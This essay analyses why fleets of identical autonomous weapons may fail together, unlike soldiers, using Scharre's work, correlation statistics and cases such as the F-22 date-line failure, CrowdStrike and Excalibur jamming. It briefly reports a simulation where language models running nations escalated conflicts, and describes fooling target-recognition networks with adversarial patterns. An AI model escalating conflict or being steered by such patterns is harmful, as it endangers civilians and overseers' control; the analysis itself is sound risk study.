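# Correlated Failure in Machine Forces and Independent Error among Soldiers

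## The argument that identical machines fail differently from soldiers

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own once a person has switched it on. Commanders have always delegated the use of force to subordinates, and such a weapon takes over a soldier's role. But soldiers in a battalion make separate mistakes, whereas every drone of one type may run the same program and so share any fault in it. The worry is that a force of machines might err no more often than a force of soldiers but make far more of its errors at once, with catastrophic results.

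The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...", where "engage" means attack (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as long as they need no approval before they fire. It comes from the directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced one from 2012 and, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), changed the definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says the term's meaning is still disputed. The policy may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to a Bloomberg story that Formosa Deportiva published in Spanish as *El Pentágono ve un papel más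 amplio para la IA*.

American planning has moved towards such weapons. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved targeting doctrine stating that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (NDTV). A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on the next steps towards a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

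### Delegating force to people and to programs

No commander can give direct orders to ten thousand soldiers. Armies divide into battalions, companies, platoons, squads and teams mainly because human attention is limited, Paul Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. At each level, a subordinate receives a task and some limits and works out the rest. The guidance can be quite vague. Scharre gave the example of soldiers who are told that they may defend themselves but must not start a war, which a person can interpret on the spot. Subordinates can also refuse orders, and Scharre recalled dictatorships that fell because troops would not fire on protesters.

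When a commander delegates to an autonomous weapon, people write the targeting criteria beforehand and choose when and where to launch, and the program selects and attacks the targets. The Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area and dives into any enemy radar it detects, already works this way. Its operators need to know roughly where radars are likely to be, but they do not choose which one it hits.

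Armies must train every new pilot, however many they have already trained, so pilots stay scarce. Software may cost a great deal to write, but another copy costs almost nothing. Scharre gave a round figure of ten thousand drones on the front line in Ukraine, which need about ten thousand people to fly them. With autonomy, one person could launch a hundred. That is much of the military appeal, but it is also the source of the worry, because a single program's judgement would replace the separate judgements of ten thousand operators.

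A copy is one fielded unit that runs the same software or AI model as the others of its type, and a fleet is all the copies of one design in operation at one time. Copies may still differ in wear, in the condition of their sensors and in what those sensors detect. A shared flaw is a defect present in every copy because all have the same design, training, update or order. It can remain harmless for years. The trigger is the input or condition that turns the flaw into a failure, and a fleet fails together only if the trigger reaches many copies at about the same time.

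### Independence and correlation

Suppose two automatic guns guard an airfield, and each wrongly fires on a friendly aircraft one night in a hundred. That error rate does not determine how often both guns will fail on the same night.

If the guns err independently, the first gun's failure tonight doesn't change the chance that the second will fail. The chance that both fail on a given night is then one in a hundred times one in a hundred, or one in ten thousand. If the guns instead share a flaw and always meet the conditions that trigger it at the same time, they always fail together, on one night in a hundred. Most real pairs would be somewhere between these extremes. The table gives the average results over ten thousand nights for both extremes and an invented middle case.

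| Relation between the guns' errors | Nights when both err | Nights when only one errs | Nights without error | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 198 | 9,801 | 200 |
| Partly correlated | 20 | 160 | 9,820 | 200 |
| Always together | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 200 |

All three pairs of guns make the same total number of errors, so an inspector who counted each gun's errors separately would give the pairs the same mark. The pairs differ in how many nights the airfield suffers two errors at once. The pair that always fails together also has the most nights without any error, so it could look like the safest for quite a long time.

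Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Engineers measure this with the error correlation (ρ), which is 0 in the first row of the table and 1 in the last. Its formula appears with the mathematics of harm.

A common cause can make units fail together even if they don't influence one another. The nuclear plant at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had redundancy in its 13 backup generators, which were more than it needed, so that some could fail. In 2011 a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of them. Multiplying the small chances of a dozen separate breakdowns would have put the risk at practically zero. An event in which one cause disables several systems that had seemed independent is usually called a common-mode failure.

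### Scharre's argument

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applied this thinking to weapons. According to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), he had led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive. In the 2016 report he set aside law and ethics, assumed that an autonomous weapon would work properly under most conditions, and asked what would happen when it did not.

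Scharre starts with a single weapon's damage potential, which is the harm it could do between the moment it begins to fail and the moment a person can correct it. That depends on the warhead, the number of rounds on board, the rate of fire, the area within reach and how long it takes before anyone can intervene. He then imagines several anti-radar weapons with the same sensor, the same targeting program and the same fault, so that each mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

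The same fault does more harm as people leave more of the work to the machine. The HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes at a target its crew has chosen, and the crew can stop firing after one bad shot. A Harpy has more than two and a half hours to find a wrong target, but it destroys itself on the first hit. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles, which was hypothetical when this comparison was made, could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking wrong targets until its missiles ran out.

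Because a software flaw in one system is probably present in every identical system, Scharre next asks militaries to consider the *aggregate damage potential*, the harm that all weapons of one type in operation could do if they failed together. If one faulty drone in a hypothetical fleet can hit four wrong targets with its four missiles, two hundred such drones can hit eight hundred. This figure is an upper limit on the harm and doesn't include the probability that the whole fleet fails. A planner would need to estimate that too, since Scharre himself defines risk by both probability and consequence.

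Scharre argues that people differ from the fleet because they are "idiosyncratic", so several people in the same situation may reach quite different conclusions. One person's mistake can kill many, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands would "make precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way". He regards this variety as a built-in protection against mass failure.

Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but argues that a fleet of them could still fail catastrophically, with heavy civilian casualties, escalation in a crisis, or mass fratricide (the killing of one's own side) across a whole front. If a thousand soldiers each make a grave error on one day in a hundred, independently, they make about ten errors a day in total and would practically never make even fifty in one day. If a thousand copies of one machine fail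 on one day in a thousand, but always together, they average only one error a day, but about once in three years all thousand fail on the same day.

Scharre also warns that small probabilities mislead people. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide sounds safe, but it could cause hundreds of such incidents over millions of encounters with friendly forces. This warning applies equally to independent and correlated errors, because the expected number of failures doesn't depend on whether they happen together.

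Scharre's 2016 report mainly compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which wait for a person to approve each target. It does not directly compare a fleet with an army of soldiers. His remarks about human variety apply readily to soldiers, but the wider argument needs more support than he set out to give it. Others have since repeated the central claim in newer settings. An article in Small Wars Journal recalls the US Patriot air-defence battery that shot down a British Tornado aircraft in 2003, and contrasts that failure in one battery with a present-day failure that would recur wherever the same AI model was running.

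### The argument in numbered premises

Set out in full, with soldiers as the comparison, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Copies share flaws.** A defect in the design, training, update or order of one copy is present in all of them, so a trigger that reaches many copies will make many fail together. This is Scharre's claim about identical systems.

2. **Soldiers' errors are largely independent.** Soldiers differ in experience, temperament and attention, and in what they can see from where they stand. A mistake by one of them is therefore weak evidence that the others are making it too. "Largely" matters here, because the argument needs soldiers to be much less correlated than copies and does not need their correlation to be zero.

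3. **Soldiers check one another, and copies do not.** A check is a second person or system that can notice an error and stop it before harm is done. The soldier next to a man who is aiming at the wrong house may see that it is the wrong house. A second copy with the same view would run the same program and arrive at the same wrong answer. Scharre comes near to this when he observes that soldiers who heard a radio order to attack their own side might well dismiss it as an enemy trick, whereas an autonomous system lacks the flexibility to ignore it. He has in mind people who resist bad orders or supervise machines; the claim about comrades goes a step further.

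4. **Many failures at once are worse than the same number spread out.** An army that shoots down one of its own aircraft can ground the weapon and look for the cause before it loses a second. If it shoots down fifty in an hour, it learns the same lesson too late. Scharre notes that the Patriot shootings of 2003, tragic as they were, did not change the course of the war.

5. **So, at an equal average error rate, delegation to copies carries the greater risk of catastrophe.**

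The argument depends on premise 4 more than its plain wording suggests. Even if the first three premises were all true, a commander who cared only about the expected number of wrongful deaths would have no reason to prefer soldiers, just as the total of 200 gives no reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

The phrase "equal average error rate" is also ambiguous. If the rate counts every error, including those that somebody stops in time, checks give soldiers an advantage on top of their independence. If it counts only errors that end in harm, it already reflects the benefit of ordinary checks, and premise 3 can add only that checks keep a small failure from growing into a large one. On either reading, the conclusion assumes equal rates, so someone could accept it and still choose machines, believing that they err so much less often that the rare disaster is worth risking.

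The argument so far concerns copies of a single design. A commander could instead field machines of several designs, hoping that separately made programs fail on different inputs. Scharre raised a similar idea in the 80,000 Hours interview. Nuclear early-warning crews want two unrelated ways of detecting a missile launch, such as satellites and radar, and he suggested that very risky uses of AI might likewise pair one algorithm with another trained on different data. If such programs do fail separately, the argument is an objection only to uniform fleets, and an army can address it by buying several designs. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, a fleet from five suppliers may behave much like a fleet from one, and the difference between machines and soldiers remains.

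## How correlation changes the distribution of harm

A wrongful engagement here means an attack on something the commander did not intend to hit, such as a friendly aircraft or a civilian truck. If a force has 1,000 units, whether soldiers or machines, and each has a 1% chance of committing one wrongful engagement during an operation and cannot commit more than one, the force will commit ten per operation on average, however correlated the errors are. Correlation changes how far the number in a single operation is likely to be from ten.

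### From correlation to spread

For two units with the same error rate *p*, the error correlation is

ρ = [P(both err) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

The numerator is the chance of a joint failure beyond what independence would give, and the denominator is the largest value that excess can reach. In the middle row of the airfield table, both guns erred on 20 nights in 10,000, which is 19 more than independence would give. The largest possible excess was 99, so ρ was 19/99, or about 0.19.

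The spread of the total follows from ρ in a few steps. Count each unit as 1 if it errs and 0 if it doesn't. Its variance, the average squared distance from its own mean, is p(1 − p). The variance of a total is the sum of all the single variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of units, and the covariance of two units with correlation ρ is ρp(1 − p). A force of *n* units has *n* variances and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so

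variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes through the same steps for a language model that answers one question several times and takes a vote.

With independent units, the bracket equals 1, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3, so most operations have between seven and thirteen wrongful engagements. With ρ = 0.1, the bracket grows to 100.9 and the standard deviation to about 32. If all the units fail together, the standard deviation is about 99. Even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect because a thousand units form nearly a million ordered pairs, and the small covariances of those pairs add up to far more than the thousand individual variances.

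Statisticians call the bracket the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish, who in 1965 worked out how much precision a survey loses when it samples people in clusters, such as neighbourhoods. Dividing by it gives the effective number of independent units,

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

which is how many independent units would have an equally variable failure rate. At ρ = 0.1 a thousand machines count for about ten. Buying more of them hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out. A million machines at ρ = 0.1 still count for ten.

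The value 0.1 is only an illustration, and real correlations can be much higher. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 among five language models voting on the same packages, which makes the five equivalent to about 1.6 independent voters. That figure measures the correlation of the models' answers, and good models agree largely because they are right. The correlation of their errors could be higher or lower.

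### One correlation, several patterns

The effective number describes only the spread. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls using it in place of a full probability model a "first-order heuristic". This is a limitation in the thousand-unit force, where quite different arrangements produce the same ρ of about 0.1.

In one arrangement, the units err independently in nine operations out of ten and all share a single outcome, good or bad, in the other. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses this model for AI agents that run on the same base model. In a second, the error rate varies between operations and is close to zero on most days but much higher on a few. This is the beta-binomial model, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends over the heuristic. In a third, the force is divided into ten sectors of a hundred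 machines each. A trigger such as a jammer covers one sector at a time, and every machine in that sector fails.

| How the units fail | ρ | Operations with no wrongful engagement | Operations with 50 or more | Operations in which all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 0.004% | practically none | practically none |
| Occasionally sharing one outcome | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
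| With an error rate that varies by operation | 0.1 | 65% | 6% | practically none |
| Sector by sector | 0.1 | 90% | 10% | practically none |
| Always together | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

The three middle forces have the same average and practically the same standard deviation, but their chance of at least fifty wrongful engagements ranges from one in a thousand to one in ten. *The Phases of Hierarchy* makes a similar point about majority votes, where the gain from adding voters depends on how the dependent votes cross the threshold and the effective number does not determine it. An official who knew a weapon's error rate and its ρ could not tell how likely a catastrophe was without also knowing what the machines have in common and how often it goes wrong.

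Increasing the size of the force does not dilute this kind of risk. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, proved this for firms whose AI agents run on one underlying model. They used expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst few per cent of cases. In the worst 5% of operations, the thousand independent units average about 17 wrongful engagements and the thousand identical units average 200. If the force grows to a million, average failures in those operations settle close to 1% of the force for independent units but stay at 20% for identical ones.

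### Three ways for harm to grow

The calculations so far give only the number of failures. Premise 4 of the argument, that many failures at once are worse than the same number spread out, is about harm. Whether it holds depends on how harm grows with the number of failures, and three simple rules for that growth give different answers.

| Rule for harm | Independent units | ρ = 0.1 | Identical units |
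|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to failures: expected harm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Square of failures: expected harm | 110 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| One failure is enough: chance of disaster | over 99.99% | 10% to 90%, depending on the pattern | 1% |

In the first case, each failure does the same harm whatever else happens that day, so expected harm is ten in every column and premise 4 is false. Harm to civilians comes closest to fitting this assumption, because a family killed at a checkpoint has lost as much on a day with one such killing as on a day with a hundred. But a hundred strikes in an hour can overwhelm the hospitals that would have saved some of the wounded, so the fit is imperfect.

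Now suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten failures together do a hundred times the harm of one. The expected square of a quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean, so expected harm is 9.9 + 100 for the independent force and 9,900 + 100 for the identical one, about ninety times as much. Harm from friendly fire across a front probably grows in a similar way. An air force that loses one aircraft to its own missiles still flies the next day, but one that loses fifty in a morning may have nothing left to cover the troops below, and the enemy can attack through the gap. Nobody has measured how fast the harm grows, and the square is used here for convenience. The identical force has the higher expected harm as long as each further failure does more harm than the one before.

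The last rule reverses the ranking. If one wrongful strike is a disaster and further strikes make it no worse, a thousand independent units will almost certainly cause a disaster in any given operation, while identical units will cause one in one operation out of a hundred. Correlation helps because it concentrates the failures in a few very bad operations and leaves the rest without any. A commander with that worry should want his machines to be as alike as possible, which is a difficulty for the argument against them.

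A disaster that takes several failures falls between these cases. In the thousand-unit force, independent units are more dangerous if eighteen or fewer wrongful engagements are enough to cause the disaster, and identical units are more dangerous if it takes nineteen or more. This threshold falls as the units become more reliable. At an error rate of one in 100,000, identical units are more dangerous if the disaster takes three or more failures.

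### How many mistakes a crisis can absorb

Escalation is the obvious candidate for a harm that a single strike can cause. Scharre thinks states may hold back from sending armed autonomous drones on patrol in peacetime, but finds it entirely plausible that they would send them when tension is high, since a drone risks no crew and can react faster than a remote operator. Just one such drone could cause escalation by attacking a target that would be legitimate in war when its commander wanted no shooting at all. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, likewise warn that even rigorously tested weapons could behave unpredictably, escalating a conflict and endangering strategic stability.

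AI in the command post may make the first strike still more dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) warns that conflicts could escalate rapidly and unintentionally if the AI that militaries use to recommend or make decisions is not robust. It cites a 2024 experiment in which language models ran eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated in some form, even from a neutral start. Those models are now old, and the report also says that robust AI might avoid some of the errors of judgement that make human conflicts worse.

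Past nuclear false alarms complicate the one-strike rule. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. His reasoning depended on the number being small, so it would not have applied in 1980, when a faulty computer chip in the United States produced a warning of 2,200 Soviet missiles. The national security adviser was about to call the president when the air defence command found the mistake. But even a single missile can cause alarm. In 1995 Russian officers thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile meant to blind their satellites before a larger attack, and the nuclear briefcase reached President Yeltsin.

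These were false reports of attacks, not wrongful strikes, so they show only how people under pressure interpret numbers. An opponent who reasons as Petrov did may treat one stray strike as an accident and two hundred in the same minute as war. That opponent's threshold is higher than one, so identical machines may lose the advantage they have against an opponent who responds to the first shot. A planner can't know beforehand which kind of opponent he faces, and I would not base a purchase of identical weapons on the hope that it is one who responds to the first shot.

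### A shared flaw and a shared trigger

Whether copies with a shared flaw fail together depends on when they meet its trigger, as two American cases show.

On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the date change. According to Scharre, the air force nearly lost the aircraft. All eight jets failed together because they shared the same flaw and crossed the line on the same flight.

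The Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 also shared a weakness. The battery that shot down a British Tornado had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly did not work properly. Scharre thinks the same conditions would have recurred, given enough encounters. The day after the shooting, an American F-16 pilot found a Patriot radar locked onto him and destroyed the radar. But with 60 batteries deployed and 41,000 coalition sorties, the dangerous encounters were scattered. The batteries did not all open fire at once, and despite their common design, they erred somewhat like independent units.

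Suppose every copy in the thousand-unit force has the flaw, and each has a separate 1% chance of meeting the trigger. The failures are then independent, and ρ is zero. This can be falsely reassuring, because the fleet builds up a record of occasional, isolated errors, and that record is no guide to what happens if every copy meets the trigger at once.

Scattered triggers also leave a second kind of correlation, which comes from not knowing whether the design is flawed. Say a planner thinks there is one chance in ten that a new design is flawed, and that a flawed copy would meet its trigger in one operation out of ten. Each machine's overall error rate is again 1%, but the planner faces a 90% chance of no failures and a 10% chance of about a hundred, which gives a ρ of about 0.09. Because different machines would meet the trigger at different times, the hundred failures would be spread out,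 and the commander would have some chance to notice and stop.

### The time it takes to halt a fleet

The commander's chance to halt the fleet limits the loss. Suppose all thousand identical machines start failing at the beginning of a ten-hour operation and together make wrongful engagements at a steady rate of a hundred an hour. If the commander can halt the fleet half an hour after the first wrongful engagement, about fifty targets are lost instead of a thousand. In general, the loss is at most the rate of wrongful engagements multiplied by the time to halt, and it never exceeds the fleet's aggregate damage potential.

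Halting the identical fleet greatly reduces its expected harm. Under the square rule, a 1% chance of fifty failures gives an expected harm of 25, compared with 10,000 for the same fleet with no halt and 110 for the independent force. This comparison slightly favors the machines, because the independent force is not halted. If it also stopped half an hour after its first error, its expected harm would be only about 3, but it would stop during nearly every operation, typically about an hour in. The identical fleet would stop in only one operation in a hundred.

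This estimate depends on whether half an hour is realistic, including the time people need to understand what is wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators with some 2,000 alarms in the control room took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that a pressure valve had stuck open. At a hundred wrongful engagements an hour, that delay would result in about 230. Even after people discover the problem, they may be unable to stop some weapons. Scharre notes that it may be impossible to recall Harpies already in the air.

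Stopping one failure does not prevent the next. After the Tornado was lost, the Patriots went into a standby mode to prevent automatic firing. Nine days later, an operator brought a battery to "ready" in response to a false missile track. The battery was set to fire automatically, and its missile killed a US Navy pilot. Human control kept the two accidents from becoming a mass shooting, as Scharre acknowledges.

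Stock exchanges had a similar problem on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices fall too fast, and these tripped more than a thousand times on one day in August 2015. An army and its enemy have no common regulator, so an army must build its own circuit breakers and trust them enough to let them stop its weapons in the middle of a battle.

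If a thousand machines fire in the same second, no halt is fast enough to stop them. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that when the harmful act is irreversible, detection cannot lower the risk of the whole fleet, and only prevention or less shared exposure can. They assume that detection comes after the act, so a commander can't use their theorem to determine whether it will. The assumption is plainly right for the first volley, but it may be wrong for everything the fleet does in the next two hours.

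### Whether only expected casualties should count

A defender of machines can reject the square rule altogether. Someone killed in a mass failure has lost no more than someone killed alone, so a thousand deaths in one operation are as bad as ten deaths in each of a hundred operations. On this view, treating the identical fleet's errors as worse because they happen together puts publicity ahead of the people killed. If the machines cause even slightly fewer deaths on average, the defender can argue, an army that refuses them lets more people die just to spread the deaths more evenly across operations.

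I think the objection is right about the value of lives but wrong about what follows. Expected casualties include more than the people killed in wrongful engagements. If fifty aircraft are lost in one morning and the front collapses, the people who die in the retreat count too, as do those who die because the war is lost. So if the fiftieth failure causes more deaths than the first, correlation raises expected casualties, and it matters even to someone who cares about nothing else.

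A force may also be destroyed before its losses can average out. If each operation carries a 1% chance of total failure, the chance of at least one such failure over a hundred operations is 63%. An insurer can recover from a terrible year by collecting premiums in the next, but a state that loses its army in the fortieth operation does not fight the other sixty. It gets no benefit from the clean record that identical machines would have built up in them. *Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks* makes a related point about networks in which one failure sets off others. The number of failures there often falls into two clusters, one small and one very large, so the average does not describe the real risk. The distribution alone does not determine how much to fear the large cluster.

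The reply applies only where bunched failures set off something worse. For strikes on civilians far from any front, the objector may be right, and the force with the lower average harm should be preferred. In the border crisis, counting every consequence favours identical machines. Where harm grows with the square of the number of failures in an operation, identical machines could still match the independent force if each erred about once in 9,000 operations, about ninety times less often than each member of that force. But if fifty losses in one operation would lose the war, no such gain in reliability would be enough, because the independent force almost never suffers fifty and the identical one suffers a thousand whenever it fails.

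## How one flaw or order reaches every machine

Premise 1 holds that many machines can fail together because a defect in one copy is present in all of them. Engineers may build the defect into the design or send it out later in an update. Machines may also fail together because they all rely on one outside service, because an enemy has found a countermeasure that works against the whole type, or because a commander has sent all of them the same mistaken order. Each of these causes except the mistaken order has a well-documented case. In those cases the machines stopped working or missed their targets. Documented examples of many machines attacking the wrong target at once are much harder to find.

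### A defect in the design

The F-22s that failed at the International Date Line were flying from Hawaii to Okinawa in February 2007. Scharre describes a total computer failure, based on a CNN broadcast with Don Shepperd, a retired air force general. In the transcript in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*, Shepperd said more specifically that the jets had lost their navigation, part of their communications and their fuel systems. The number of jets is uncertain. Scharre gives eight, The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) gives six, and FlightGlobal gives twelve. The pilots could still fly, and their tankers led them back to Hawaii. Shepperd thought they could have been in real trouble in bad weather or if they had lost the tankers.

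He blamed an error in a couple of lines of code among millions. According to iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash*, the problem seems to have been the change in longitude from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. A program that subtracted each position from the next would compute a jump of almost 360 degrees at that point, although the aircraft had moved only a few metres. It is unclear whether the F-22's code did anything like this, because the air force declined to discuss the details.

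*Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007) mentions that the squadron had recently deployed to Alaska. That trip doesn't cross the date line, so the jets could have carried the same flaw without any sign of trouble. Engineers corrected the code in about two days, and the air force began fixing roughly 87 aircraft, most of which had not been on the flight to Japan. The flaw caused a loss of function on that flight, but all the jets got back.

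### A faulty update

An update can add a flaw to machines that have worked for years, or trigger one they already have. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike triggered an existing flaw on millions of computers.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software checks computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company sends Falcon small files of patterns to look for, and these change much more often than the program that reads them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July 2024 failure to a version of the program from February. That version defined a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but its code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the patterns in use had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never looked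 for the missing value. A pattern released in July required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20 and crashed Windows.

Several layers of testing had missed the mismatch. The developers' twelve automated test cases all used the wildcard. A separate validator passed the July file because it checked the file against the definition, which wrongly specified 21 values. The company had also stress-tested the new type with an earlier pattern and then released several patterns without trouble. The successful tests and releases showed only that the system worked with a wildcard in the last field.

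CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC without first trying it on a small group of customers, and withdrew it at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In those 78 minutes it crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft count reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but it included computers in hospitals and airlines. Many kept crashing and restarting, so withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet loaded it. Ten days later, about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online.

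The company has since begun releasing new files in stages. Each file goes to a small test group and then to larger groups, with a wait after each step, and engineers withdraw it if problems appear. This would probably have caught the July file, because computers crashed almost as soon as they loaded it. It would do much less against a fault like the F-22's. If the first fifty aircraft to get an update spend the trial week over Virginia, none of them crosses the date line and the fault goes undetected.

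Waiting also leaves machines exposed to new threats. CrowdStrike designed these files to respond to such threats "at operational speed", and an army whose drones have just met a new kind of jamming will be under much greater pressure to send the fix to all of them immediately.

The CrowdStrike failure also stopped the computers from working. An update to a weapon could do damage without causing a crash. If it changed how the weapon classified vehicles, the change would be harder to notice than a blue screen.

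### A service that every machine uses

In August 2025, the US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, failed worldwide. About two dozen boats lost communications and drifted for almost an hour. Reuters reported the incident from internal Navy documents in a story that Marine Link ran as *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026).

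None of the boats needed to have a fault for this to happen. Starlink connects drone boats from two rival makers, BlackSea and Saronic, so a navy that bought from both would still have had the same weakness. Premise 1 is therefore too narrow, because it covers only copies that share a flaw. Different kinds of machines can also fail together if they share a source of data, power or positioning. Soldiers share services too, and an infantry company may have only one radio network, but if it fails they can still see, talk to one another and decide what to do.

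A fleet can also be large enough to overload a service it depends on. In tests in April 2025, Starlink struggled to keep a solid connection because controlling several boats and flying drones took so much data, according to a Navy safety report that Reuters reviewed. The report also found fault with radios and a network system from two other companies. In a case like this, each machine might work perfectly alone, and a trial with two or three would not reveal the problem.

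Someone may also cause the failure deliberately. Reuters had earlier reported that Musk unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops as they tried to retake territory. Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute think tank, still considers the service worth the risk because it is cheap and available almost everywhere. The Pentagon's chief information officer told Reuters that the department uses several resilient systems for its network.

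The boats off California stopped working. One remedy would be to give them enough autonomy to finish the mission without a link, but then nobody could call them back until the link returned.

### A countermeasure that works on every copy

Accidents trigger a shared flaw by chance, but an enemy looks for the trigger and tries to use it when it will do the most damage. He can use whatever he learns from one copy against the others.

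The Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Russian units in Ukraine defeated it largely by jamming, which means broadcasting noise on the GPS frequencies to drown out the satellite signals. Daniel Patt, also of the Hudson Institute, told Congress in March 2024 that the shell hit its targets 70% of the time when first used in Ukraine and 6% of the time six weeks later, as quoted in Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). He added that a new weapon performs at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge.

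The New York Times reported a slower decline, according to Kyiv Post. In reports on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023, the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. These are probably the better figures because they cover a known number of shells over known dates, although the data for the later months were incomplete. Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by Sun Journal, put the rate below 10% before Ukraine abandoned the shell. The accounts differ on how quickly the hit rate fell but hardly at all on how low it fell. A gun crew needs about two shells for each hit at a 55% hit rate and about seventeen at 6%.

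The same jamming can work against other designs. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* cites leaked American documents indicating that it may have reduced the accuracy of JDAM, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a GPS-guided one. The American arms company Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war, where they also struggled. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites a person with direct knowledge who said the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could derail flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone had trouble with jamming at the time and that a newer model had dealt with the problem.

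An enemy might also find a countermeasure against the program that recognises targets. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on neural networks, programs that learn from examples. The networks generally matched people at identifying objects, but they also mistook patterns that looked like static for animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Those networks are long out of date, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But an enemy who captured one drone could test patterns on it for weeks, then paint the one that worked on all his trucks.

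Excalibur's decline was a loss of function, but the hit rate doesn't show whether the misses were harmless, because it doesn't measure where those shells fell.

### An order sent to the whole fleet

Without a documented case of a mistaken order, we have to use a thought experiment. A headquarters has a thousand armed drones in the air, all hunting rocket launchers. The enemy has begun to hide launchers on civilian lorries, so a staff officer adds lorries with covered loads to the target criteria. He means to limit the change to one strip of forest but forgets to enter the boundary. A few seconds later, every drone on the front treats a covered load as a sign of a launcher. The drones' security checks accept the order because it comes from an authorised officer and has the correct format. They can't detect that it differs from what he intended.

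Now suppose a division of soldiers receives the same order. It has three brigades, each with three battalions, each with three companies, each with three platoons. Every commander has to turn the order into instructions for his own unit, and any of them might question an order to shoot at bread lorries. Say that each has a 30% chance of noticing the mistake and holding the order back, independently of the others. A platoon acts on the order only if four commanders in a row miss the mistake, which has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of happening. On average, about 19 of the 81 platoons act on it. All 81 would do so only if all 120 commanders missed the mistake, which would practically never happen.

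The 30% is invented, and the comparison depends heavily on the word "independently". If every commander has read the same intelligence report about lorries, they may all find the order perfectly sensible, and 81 platoons will open fire. Commanders who question bad orders will also hold up some good ones. If each of them wrongly stops a sound order 5% of the time, about 15 of the 81 platoons will not get it when they need it, while the drones would all have had it within seconds. An army could easily lose more through those delays than through the occasional mistaken order. (Whether soldiers refuse an order that they know to be wrong is a separate matter.)

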